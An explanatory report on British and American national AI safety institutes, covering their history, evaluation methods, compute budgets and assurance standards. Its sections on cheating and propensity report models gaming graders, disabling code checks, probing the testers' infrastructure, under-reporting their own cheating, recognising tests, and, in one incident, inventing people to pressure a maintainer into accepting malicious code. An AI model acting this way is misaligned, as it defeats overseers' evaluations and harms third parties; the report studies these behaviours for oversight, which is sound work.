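# Evaluation and assurance in national AI safety bodies

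## The public bodies and the three kinds of work they are asked to do

A national AI safety body is a government organisation that tests the most capable AI models and studies the risks they pose. The United Kingdom launched the first one, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, and the United States created a counterpart the same month. Both have since been renamed, and both test some models before release. Neither decides whether a model may go on sale. Buyers, regulators and the public often want more than a test; they want good grounds for trusting a system or company. Providing those grounds is usually called assurance, which has its own methods and suppliers.

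### Frontier models and the case for public testing

In this field, a model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 would not be one today. The wider term, frontier AI, also includes the systems built around the models, meaning the hardware and software through which people use them.

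The scope of the term is disputed, as ministers conceded in the British institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023). They also asked the institute to examine some narrow systems, built for a single task, where the potential for harm was high. Because the institute could not test everything, it chose what to test by estimating each model's risk from the computing power used to train it and how accessible it would be (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It treated both measures as proxies until it had something more rigorous.

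Governments started this work in 2023, after OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, compared the release to Sputnik. The founding document gives more practical reasons for a public tester. Most testing of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard of quality, and nobody outside, including governments, could verify the results. A public tester would be free of commercial pressure, and ministers would learn something about the technology before they wrote rules for it. The department also held that only governments could run evaluations that bear on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

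That last argument is probably the hardest to answer, since a private firm cannot gain access to state secrets just by hiring people. But the AI Safety Institute also keeps the details of its own methods confidential, so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and it publishes only some of its results. Outsiders therefore get a tester with different incentives from the company's, but they still cannot fully check its findings, just as they could not check the company's own.

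### What the two institutes were first set up to do

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team formed in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, reported that the prime minister had announced the taskforce's permanent successor on 26 October. The institute was launched on 2 November at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, world leaders and frontier AI companies agreed there to collaborate on safety testing, and the institute was Britain's contribution.

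The AI Safety Institute had three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers who otherwise had no clear channel. Its mission was to "minimise surprise" from sudden advances. Ministers said that it was not a regulator, would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not designate any system as safe. They defined an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties, which was not a pass/fail test and set no conditions for deployment. Three months later the institute, which by then had two dozen researchers, described itself as an independent evaluator that supplied "a secondary check".

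The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST explained in 2024 that it established the body at President Biden's direction, partly to carry out duties that his executive order on AI had given the department. Much of the early plan concerned measurement. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) described a body that would work to establish testing metrics and standards. Its mission covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

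Documents from this period can confuse readers because both governments shortened the name to AISI. Since 2025, only the British body has used that abbreviation.

### New names and new departments

Technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the British body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. He said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that its staff were scientists who were not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that they would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team on criminal misuse would work alongside the Home Office.

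Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to accept, at least for bias. A year earlier, the AI Safety Institute had tested a language model's career recommendations for invented teenagers. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model proposed becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. In the second case, it mostly proposed becoming a historian. The founding document had put biased outputs among the first priorities for testing, but from February 2025 they were outside the institute's focus. A later statement that the institute has tested a model is therefore not evidence about bias.

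The AI Security Institute changed departments when the prime minister changed. Andy Burnham took office on 20 July 2026 and dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reported. Two days later, the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* set out where DSIT's parts would go. Science and innovation went to the business department, and online safety to the culture department. AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and the institute went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The stated aim was to drive AI strategy from the centre of government and speed up the transformation of public services, and ministers gave no separate reason for moving the institute.

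GOV.UK now lists the AI Security Institute as part of the Cabinet Office and gives its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In October 2026, the institute's own website still described it as a directorate of DSIT. The move is awkward because the Cabinet Office also leads the adoption of AI across the Civil Service, so the institute now shares a department with the people urging officials to use the technology it tests. DSIT also promoted AI, so the difference is one of degree.

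On 3 June 2025, the Department of Commerce announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI would stay within the agency and serve as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CAISI remains the more convenient name because almost everything written about the center predates the order.

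The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* printed in full, applies the term "superintelligence" to the same technologies as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. This could easily mislead, because the word ordinarily means a machine far more capable than any human. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a different definition. Until the president or Congress adopts one, an American evaluation of an "SI system" is an evaluation of an AI system, however capable that system is.

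The center's remit has narrowed in much the same way as that of its British counterpart. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) focuses its evaluations on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and individual rights are no longer part of its remit. It has also gained more nationally focused tasks, including assessing foreign systems for hidden backdoors and representing American interests against what NIST calls burdensome regulation abroad.

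The U.S. center for AI safety still formally belongs to the Commerce Department. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will politicise the center's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is only about an eighth of the British institute's.

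### Crash tests, laboratories and certificates

These bodies are asked to do three kinds of work that people often confuse. Evaluation means testing a model to measure what it can do and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that a developer adds to prevent misuse or harmful behaviour. Third-party evaluation is testing by someone independent of both the system's maker and whoever buys or uses it. Assurance means using evidence and argument to give a named audience, such as a buyer, a regulator or the public, justified confidence in a stated claim.

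Cars illustrate the differences. In a crash test, engineers drive a car into a wall and measure what happens to a dummy inside. The manufacturer can run this test itself, but a sceptical buyer has more reason to believe the figures if an independent laboratory runs the same test. For a roadworthiness certificate, an inspector states, to anyone with a reason to ask, that the car met a fixed list of requirements on a certain day, without crashing it. The certificate depends on a list of requirements that people accept and an issuer with the standing to say that the car meets them.

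The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs crash tests, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards, as the Associated Press noted in a comparison with AI. One agency can do all three because engineers broadly agree on what a crash test shows. Much of this agreement is still missing for AI. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute wrote that the testing of advanced AI had virtually no established standards of best practice, and it did not guarantee that its feedback to developers was accurate.

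Tests can measure an improvement in a model's safeguards without certifying that the model is secure, as a result from the British institute shows. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, described how long the institute's testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

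Suppose a hospital wants to use one of these models with patients. The figure is useful to the hospital, and more believable because the model's developer did not produce it. But the measurement cannot establish whether several hours is enough for the hospital's purposes. Somebody has to decide how much protection the setting requires, gather other relevant evidence, and take responsibility for the conclusion. The British government left most of this work to others from the start, promising in the institute's founding document that the institute would support private assurance companies and not compete with them.

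### What a public test entitles anyone to say

The central question in evaluation and assurance is what people may conclude from a public body's tests of a model, and who is entitled to state that conclusion.

In September 2026, members of parliament asked the prime minister about a Financial Times report that Anthropic, a leading American developer, had withheld its latest model from the British institute. In LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic, and that the week before it had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, ahead of its public release.

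The government spokesperson plainly meant the statement to reassure. It establishes that the institute had access to the model and examined it before the public could use it, but not what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The institute's own founding document rules out concluding from the test that GPT-6 Astra had passed. The scientists who ran the test might have described it differently.

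Sometimes the public has even less information. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By August members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped making its reports public. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in comments to the Associated Press "what role does government testing actually play" if the largest companies are also encouraged to test their own models or hire outside evaluators.

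The scientists' own assessment is cautious and falls well short of certification. In the AI Security Institute (2026) letter to Burnham of 29 November, they said that current safety techniques have significant limitations. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quoted their judgement that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

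Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee the next day and called for international agreement on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* offered companies the institute's help with "independent evaluation" of their models, work the institute already does. It also listed four guardrails Burnham wanted other countries to accept, including that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. Checking how companies conduct themselves requires access to their records and practices as well as their models, and Downing Street did not say who the experts would be.

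## What an evaluation measures and what it leaves open

In an evaluation, testers measure a property of an AI system by giving it tasks under recorded conditions and scoring what it does. They usually cannot observe the property directly. For example, nobody can inspect a model and see how good it is at breaking into computer networks, so testers pick tasks that stand in for that skill. A result therefore consists of a count, such as 22 steps completed out of 32, and an argument, usually the weaker part, that the tasks represent the property.

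In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers. It uses "construct validity" to mean that the tasks measure the intended property, and "external validity" to mean that the results hold outside the test. The wider vocabulary is still unsettled. Some testers use "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, while others call that a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise, as this report does. In August 2026, NIST used *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) to ask for public comment on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

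### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 AISI, the British institute, tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the test and is short enough to follow step by step.

Testers start by writing down how a particular ability could lead to harm, who would use it and what currently stands in their way. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) calls this risk modelling and says that nobody can turn test results into an assessment of risk without it. For Mythos Preview, the path to harm was that an attacker who already has access to a company's network could instruct a model to take control of the whole network.

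AISI could not test models by having them attack a real company, so it built a cyber range, or simulated computer network, called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI also used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters on a target machine, but these test single skills, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines.

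Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full capability. They can rewrite the instructions, add tools such as a command line, train the model further, or build software around it that feeds results back and handles errors. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the computing power in training. For Mythos Preview, the testers explicitly directed the model to attack, gave it network access and let each attempt run to 100 million tokens, the units of text, often fragments of words, that a model reads or writes. A token limit caps the computing work in an attempt.

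A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, and it compared Mythos Preview with earlier models. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The comparison between models is more reliable than the comparison with people because AISI estimated the human time instead of measuring it.

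The last step is to write a finding that claims no more than the test supports. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had access. The range had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure provides almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

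The institute tries to settle as much of an evaluation as possible before it receives a model, because developers often have a release date in mind. In its 2024 scheme, AISI wrote and approved the methods, baselines, scoring rules and expected form of the headline claims in advance, and left open only details such as the final prompts. It also wanted to define beforehand which results would count as crossing a danger threshold, but had not yet done so in 2024. Without such a threshold, someone has to judge afterwards how worrying a result such as 22 steps out of 32 is.

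### Methods and depths of testing in the 2024 scheme

The four evaluation methods AISI described in 2024 include automated question sets, agent evaluations and expert red teaming. Question sets are the cheapest. A model answers hundreds of questions, and another language model grades the answers using an expert-written marking guide. AISI checks the automatic grades against human ones, but advised against making strong claims from these tests alone. In agent evaluations, the model receives tools and works through long tasks by itself. In expert red teaming, specialists work with the model in long sessions, where they either follow a set scenario or pursue a broad goal and see how far the model helps. Red teaming gives richer evidence on fewer topics, and the specialists usually run each scenario only once.

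Human uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* likened them to randomised controlled trials, with novices or computer science students as typical participants. Of the four methods, only this one directly measures how much difference a model makes to a person. The institute's early work shows why a comparison group is needed. In 2023 the AI Safety Institute and the security firm Trail of Bits asked experts to judge how much language models could help a novice carry out a cyberattack. They had no figures for novices working without a model, and concluded only that there might be a limited number of tasks where a model helped.

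Uplift studies are slow, however, and participants have to work on harmless substitutes for the harmful task. AISI therefore planned to use the methods in three tiers of depth, moving to the next tier when a result was worrying or surprising.

| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | Elicitation by hand, new attack strategies, some expert red teaming | 1–2 weeks |
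| 3, elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes human uplift studies | Several weeks |

The danger is a false negative in the first tier, because a model that looks harmless there never reaches the experts. AISI listed this among its open scientific questions and described the tiers as a work in progress.

Practice has changed since that early scheme. In 2025 the institute standardised its elicitation experiments with a checklist that covers pilot studies, baselines and the reporting of negative results. Testers also guard more carefully against tuning a model to the test tasks. In 2024 AISI separated the tasks used for elicitation from those used for the final score. NAAIMES now recommends three separate sets: two to five tasks for initial exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

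The United States has moved towards common practice too. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, issued as a draft in January 2026, gives voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. It leaves other kinds of evaluation for later. The largest changes came from AISI's 2026 findings on computing budgets and cheating, which affect how much anyone can conclude when a model fails.

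### What a run of failures can establish

A model that fails a dangerous task in every one of *n* attempts may still be able to do it. Let *p* be the model's true success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed if testers could repeat the task indefinitely. The chance of failing once is 1 − *p*, so if the attempts are independent, the chance of failing all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which an unbroken run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

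(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When all *n* attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is the rate at which that would happen 5% of the time. At any higher rate, *n* failures would be even rarer, so testers treat higher rates as implausible. Thirty failures give an upper bound of about 9.5%, and 300 give about 1%. Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answers. The probability that the true rate lies below the bound also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before they started, so it need not be 95%.

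For its harder capture-the-flag tasks, AISI averaged five attempts per model. Five failures on a single task leave an upper bound of about 45% on the model's success rate for that task. Testers can pool 60 such tasks to get 300 attempts, and if all 300 fail, the upper bound drops to 1%. But that bound applies to the average success rate across the tasks, so the model might still be quite good at one of them.

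A low success rate may also give little reassurance if an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, put the average cost of an attempt at around $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens, so 100 attempts would cost about $1,000. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the institute's newer software for deciding when to stop a test accounts for rare successes by requiring more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, since finding even one can be the purpose of the test.

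This arithmetic assumes that the model, the elicitation and the kind of task stay the same, and each assumption can fail. The model can change while its product name stays the same. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported on a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview, which the institute tested about a month after the first. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower, the range that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. Even the same version can perform differently depending on who runs it, because, as NAAIMES warns, some providers compress a model or reduce the amount of text it can handle.

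The tasks may not represent the danger either. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so repeated failure in one area is poor evidence about the others. The formula also requires independence, which has failed in practice. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which an agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

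The formula accounts for none of this. Its bound applies only to one version of a model on one kind of task, with the tools and effort the testers supplied. Concluding from that bound that the model is safe requires a further argument, which is part of assurance.

### Scores that rise with the computing budget

Testers normally limit how many tokens a model may use on each task, to keep costs down and comparisons fair. Until late 2025, most models soon got stuck, so a higher limit seemed to add only cost. In a March 2026 study, AISI and Irregular, a security company, gave recent models much larger budgets on their private cyber tasks. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. The samples were too small for precise success rates, and AISI could not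 fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to test whether the pattern held outside cybersecurity. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI tasks from five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They set limits of 5 million to 30 million tokens, let models replace old material with summaries when they ran short of space, and let them answer more than once. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five of those attempts, it was told whether each answer was correct.

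The gains varied a great deal:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
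| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gain on FrontierMath was measured on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they did not. Which gain is more relevant depends on the use, because someone breaking into a computer can usually see whether an attempt worked, while someone using a model on an unsolved question often can't tell whether its answer is right.

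The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the researchers measured them from the usual limits, which were already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports a rise of about 25% on software tasks when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible if most of the improvement comes before the usual limits. On HealthBench, by contrast, all the models levelled off early, and more computing added almost nothing to their scores.

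For cyber tasks, the token limit affects results enough to change conclusions about progress. Testers often describe a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, AISI put the horizon of the strongest models at roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and at 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

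The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that AISI had shortened its estimate of the time in which cyber capability doubles from eight months to 4.7. The 4.7-month figure came from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. With a cap of 50 million tokens, the trend for models of the past year is about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of the extra budget. Newer models still do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark.

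Thirty failures at 2.5 million tokens put an upper bound on the success rate only at that budget. A score from a single small budget is best read as a minimum. Testers have better grounds for an upper limit if they raise the budget until the score stops improving, though someone may still find a better way to use the computing power. AISI now tests the strongest models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives an informative result.

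Repeated test runs take money and time, and public bodies testing before a release have little of either. Stopping software can reduce the number of runs by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough. In trials, it saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs without affecting the scores. However, the trials used public benchmarks such as mathematics questions, and the savings may be smaller when testers can do only a few long runs.

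### Cheating

Small budgets make a model look weaker than it is, but cheating can make it look stronger. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that breaks the rules of a task or falls outside its scope. The term does not imply intent to deceive. The researchers used a language model to search the records of cyber evaluations for such actions, refined this method to reduce false alarms, and checked it against examples that people had found by hand.

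The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models cheated at rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures because the search may have missed cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, and the institute suspects that training methods matter more than ability.

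Some models looked for published solutions online, and others attacked machines that were not part of the exercise. In one case the testers had set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but it could have worked against a less secure system.

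Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong in less than half of cases. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable as evidence, since Claude Opus 4.7 produced none in 87% of cheating cases. AISI therefore reviews the full records by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them. However, the review takes time, and AISI expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve.

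CAISI, the American center, had found the same problem earlier. Its staff wrote for NIST in late 2025 that they had used an AI tool to search their old test records for successes that came from cheating. They divided these into "solution contamination", where a model finds the answer instead of working it out, and "grader gaming", where it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the records, mostly by finding solutions online. On a coding benchmark, some models disabled the checks that their code was supposed to pass.

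The highest rate, at least 4.8%, came from an internal test in which models had to exploit a particular security flaw. Some models instead crashed the server by overloading it, and the scoring system counted that as success. CAISI recommended reading the records, closing loopholes in the tasks and stating the rules clearly to the model.

How often models cheat depends heavily on how easy it is. *BAITBENCH*, a test from August 2026, planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and agents took them in about 57% of 1,258 runs. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they worked made almost no difference to the rate, which was 56.3% with that request and 55.6% without it. These figures are not directly comparable with the British and American ones, because AISI counted attempts to cheat, CAISI counted successful cheating, and *BAITBENCH* deliberately included opportunities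 to cheat.

Cheating also affects what can be inferred from repeated failure. If reviewers strike out every success that broke the rules, they may record zero successes in thirty attempts for a model that reached its goal several times. This is reasonable if the model copied a published solution, since it has not shown that it could attack a network for which no published solution exists. But a model that breaks into a machine outside the scope of the exercise has shown a dangerous skill, even if it is not the one being tested, and a real attacker would not be bound by that scope. A careful report would list such cases separately and not merely count them as failures.

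### Ability, safeguards and tendencies

The tests discussed so far measure what a model can do. Testers also examine how well its safeguards hold and what it tends to do unprompted. People who read "the institute tested the model" can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

In May 2024 AISI (2024) recorded separately whether a model complied with a harmful request, whether its answer was correct, and whether it completed the task. A model that complies but gives a wrong answer has a weak safeguard and has shown little ability. If it refuses, the testers learn about the safeguard but not about the ability behind it. The institute therefore asks developers for a version of the model without the usual safety training, and for permission to switch filters off. Scores from those tests measure what the model could do for someone who got past its protections,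 which may be far more than it would do for an ordinary user.

Safeguard tests measure how much effort, skill and time people need to get round the protections. The formula for repeated failure is little use here because specialists learn from each failed attempt and change their approach, so their attempts are not independent. If a team finds no way through in a week, the result covers only that team and that week. It may still be valuable, especially when the team is good and testers got past earlier models' safeguards in minutes, but it cannot give a 95% upper bound on what others might manage.

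Propensity evaluations estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way when nobody has told it to. The clearest evidence that ability and tendency can differ came by accident. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of seven models on two cyber ranges. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

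Of these 19 actions, 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. The institute has since tightened internet access and begun building monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

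The other two actions came from a single run of an OpenAI model, so Mythos 5 must account for nine of the ten runs. Mythos 5 made 43 attempts in all, a rate of about one in five, but under very particular conditions. The filters were off, nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty instruction led them to believe that the task had no permitted solution. In other runs they had everything they needed and misbehaved anyway. AISI said it could not tell how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. That seems right, because a test designed to give a model every opportunity to misbehave is a poor guide to how often it does so in an office.

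Tests designed to detect this kind of unauthorised software tampering can do better. On 28 September, AISI published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra tampered with software in this way in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The government had previously cited testing of GPT-6 Astra to reassure the public.

Even a purpose-built test depends on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use, and models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an agent in a closed testing environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff, despite initial countermeasures. NAAIMES asks testers to report any sign that a model has recognised a test, but warns that a lack of signs proves little, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it. A model may also mistake a real situation for a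 test. In its report on the July incident, AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it had taken them for part of a fictional exercise.

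## What assurance claims and how it is built

Assurance means stating what follows from an evaluation result and giving people good reason to believe it. Until somebody states what follows, a hospital or a minister can do little with the result. Assurance has four parts: a claim, a standard or criterion for judging the claim, evidence, and an audience that will rely on the conclusion. Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for fractures on X-rays. The claim might be that the software is accurate enough to use on adults treated there. The criterion could be that it misses no more than 5% of fractures. The evidence could be a trial on the hospital's past X-rays, and the audience would be the doctors.

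### How engineers, officials and accountants define assurance

The most exact definition of assurance comes from engineering. The international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, 2025) defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim here is a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property. It sets limits on the property's values and on the uncertainty about them, for a given period and under given conditions. "This AI is trustworthy" is far too vague to qualify, but "The software misses fewer than 5% of fractures in adults at this hospital until its next update" would qualify if it also stated how sure the testers are.

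Engineers use "assurance" both for showing that a claim is true and for the work that makes it true, such as careful design. Most people use frontier models as continuously operating services, which the standard does not cover.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) defines AI assurance by its activities, as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". "Communicate" implies an audience, but the definition doesn't specify a claim or a criterion for judging it, and trustworthiness may mean accuracy to a doctor and fairness to a loan applicant. Such a broad definition suits the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which wants the assurance industry to grow. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) counts advice and training among the industry's products, alongside technical tools for assessing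 AI systems.

When accountants check anything other than past financial figures, they follow an international standard called ISAE 3000, reproduced in full in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). In an assurance engagement, a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion about how something measures up against criteria. The conclusion has to raise the confidence of its intended users, who must include someone other than the party responsible for what is being examined. The standard expressly excludes consulting, so accountants would not call advice assurance.

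Esther Mallowah of ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, said in ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* that practitioners can apply the assurance standard ISAE 3000 to AI, though she added that this was open to debate. The main difficulty is probably the criteria. Officials concede in the roadmap that technical standards for AI are still developing, so it is unclear what criteria AI systems, or the people assuring them, should have to meet.

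### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance, which differ in how much risk of missing a serious error the practitioner accepts. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the result must still raise users' confidence by a clearly meaningful amount.

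The wording of an assurance report's conclusion shows which level of assurance it provides. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for cyber risk before release, and an accountant checks whether it did. In a reasonable assurance report, the accountant would give the opinion that the developer complied with its policy in all material respects. In a limited assurance report, the accountant would write that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the developer did not comply. The accountant might go through the test records for every release to reach the stronger conclusion, while interviews and a sample of records might be enough for the weaker one.

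An accountant giving limited assurance must identify the criteria and plan enough work for a negative conclusion to be meaningful. A red team that reports finding no jailbreak in a week also gives a negative conclusion, but it may not have identified criteria or planned enough work to make that conclusion meaningful.

The level of assurance is also separate from the level of safety, because an accountant could give reasonable assurance that a company faithfully followed a feeble policy. And when practitioners report on a process, they ordinarily draw no conclusion about whether it will keep working. For companies that release new models every few months, that is a serious limit. (The four AI Assurance Levels, a scale made for AI audits, come up in the next section.)

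### Testing, inspection, certification and accreditation

Manufacturers, laboratories and regulators have their own vocabulary, which predates AI assurance and often appears in AI policy. ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled.

Two of the terms, accreditation and certification, already apply to AI. Schellman (2024), an American audit firm, announced that the accreditation body ANAB had accredited it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. In January 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had obtained this certification from Schellman. The inspection example in the table is invented.

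| Term | Meaning in ISO/IEC 17000 | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining characteristics of something by a set procedure | Testers count how many of 32 attack steps a model completes |
| Inspection | Examining something and determining whether it meets detailed requirements, or general ones by professional judgement | An inspector checks that staff can overrule a bank's loan-scoring system, as the bank's rules require |
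| Certification | A third party's statement that something has been shown to meet requirements | Schellman certifies Anthropic's system for managing AI |
| Accreditation | A third party's statement that a body is competent, impartial and consistent in making such checks | ANAB accredits Schellman |

Testing can end with a number, but the other three activities require a judgement about whether requirements are met. If a company makes the statement about itself, the standard calls it a declaration, not a certification. Even a certificate does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee.

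The standard also separates verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. This distinction matters for release decisions. An assessor can verify the claim "the model failed 300 times", but can at most confirm that "the model is safe to release" is plausible, because that depends on what people will do with the model later.

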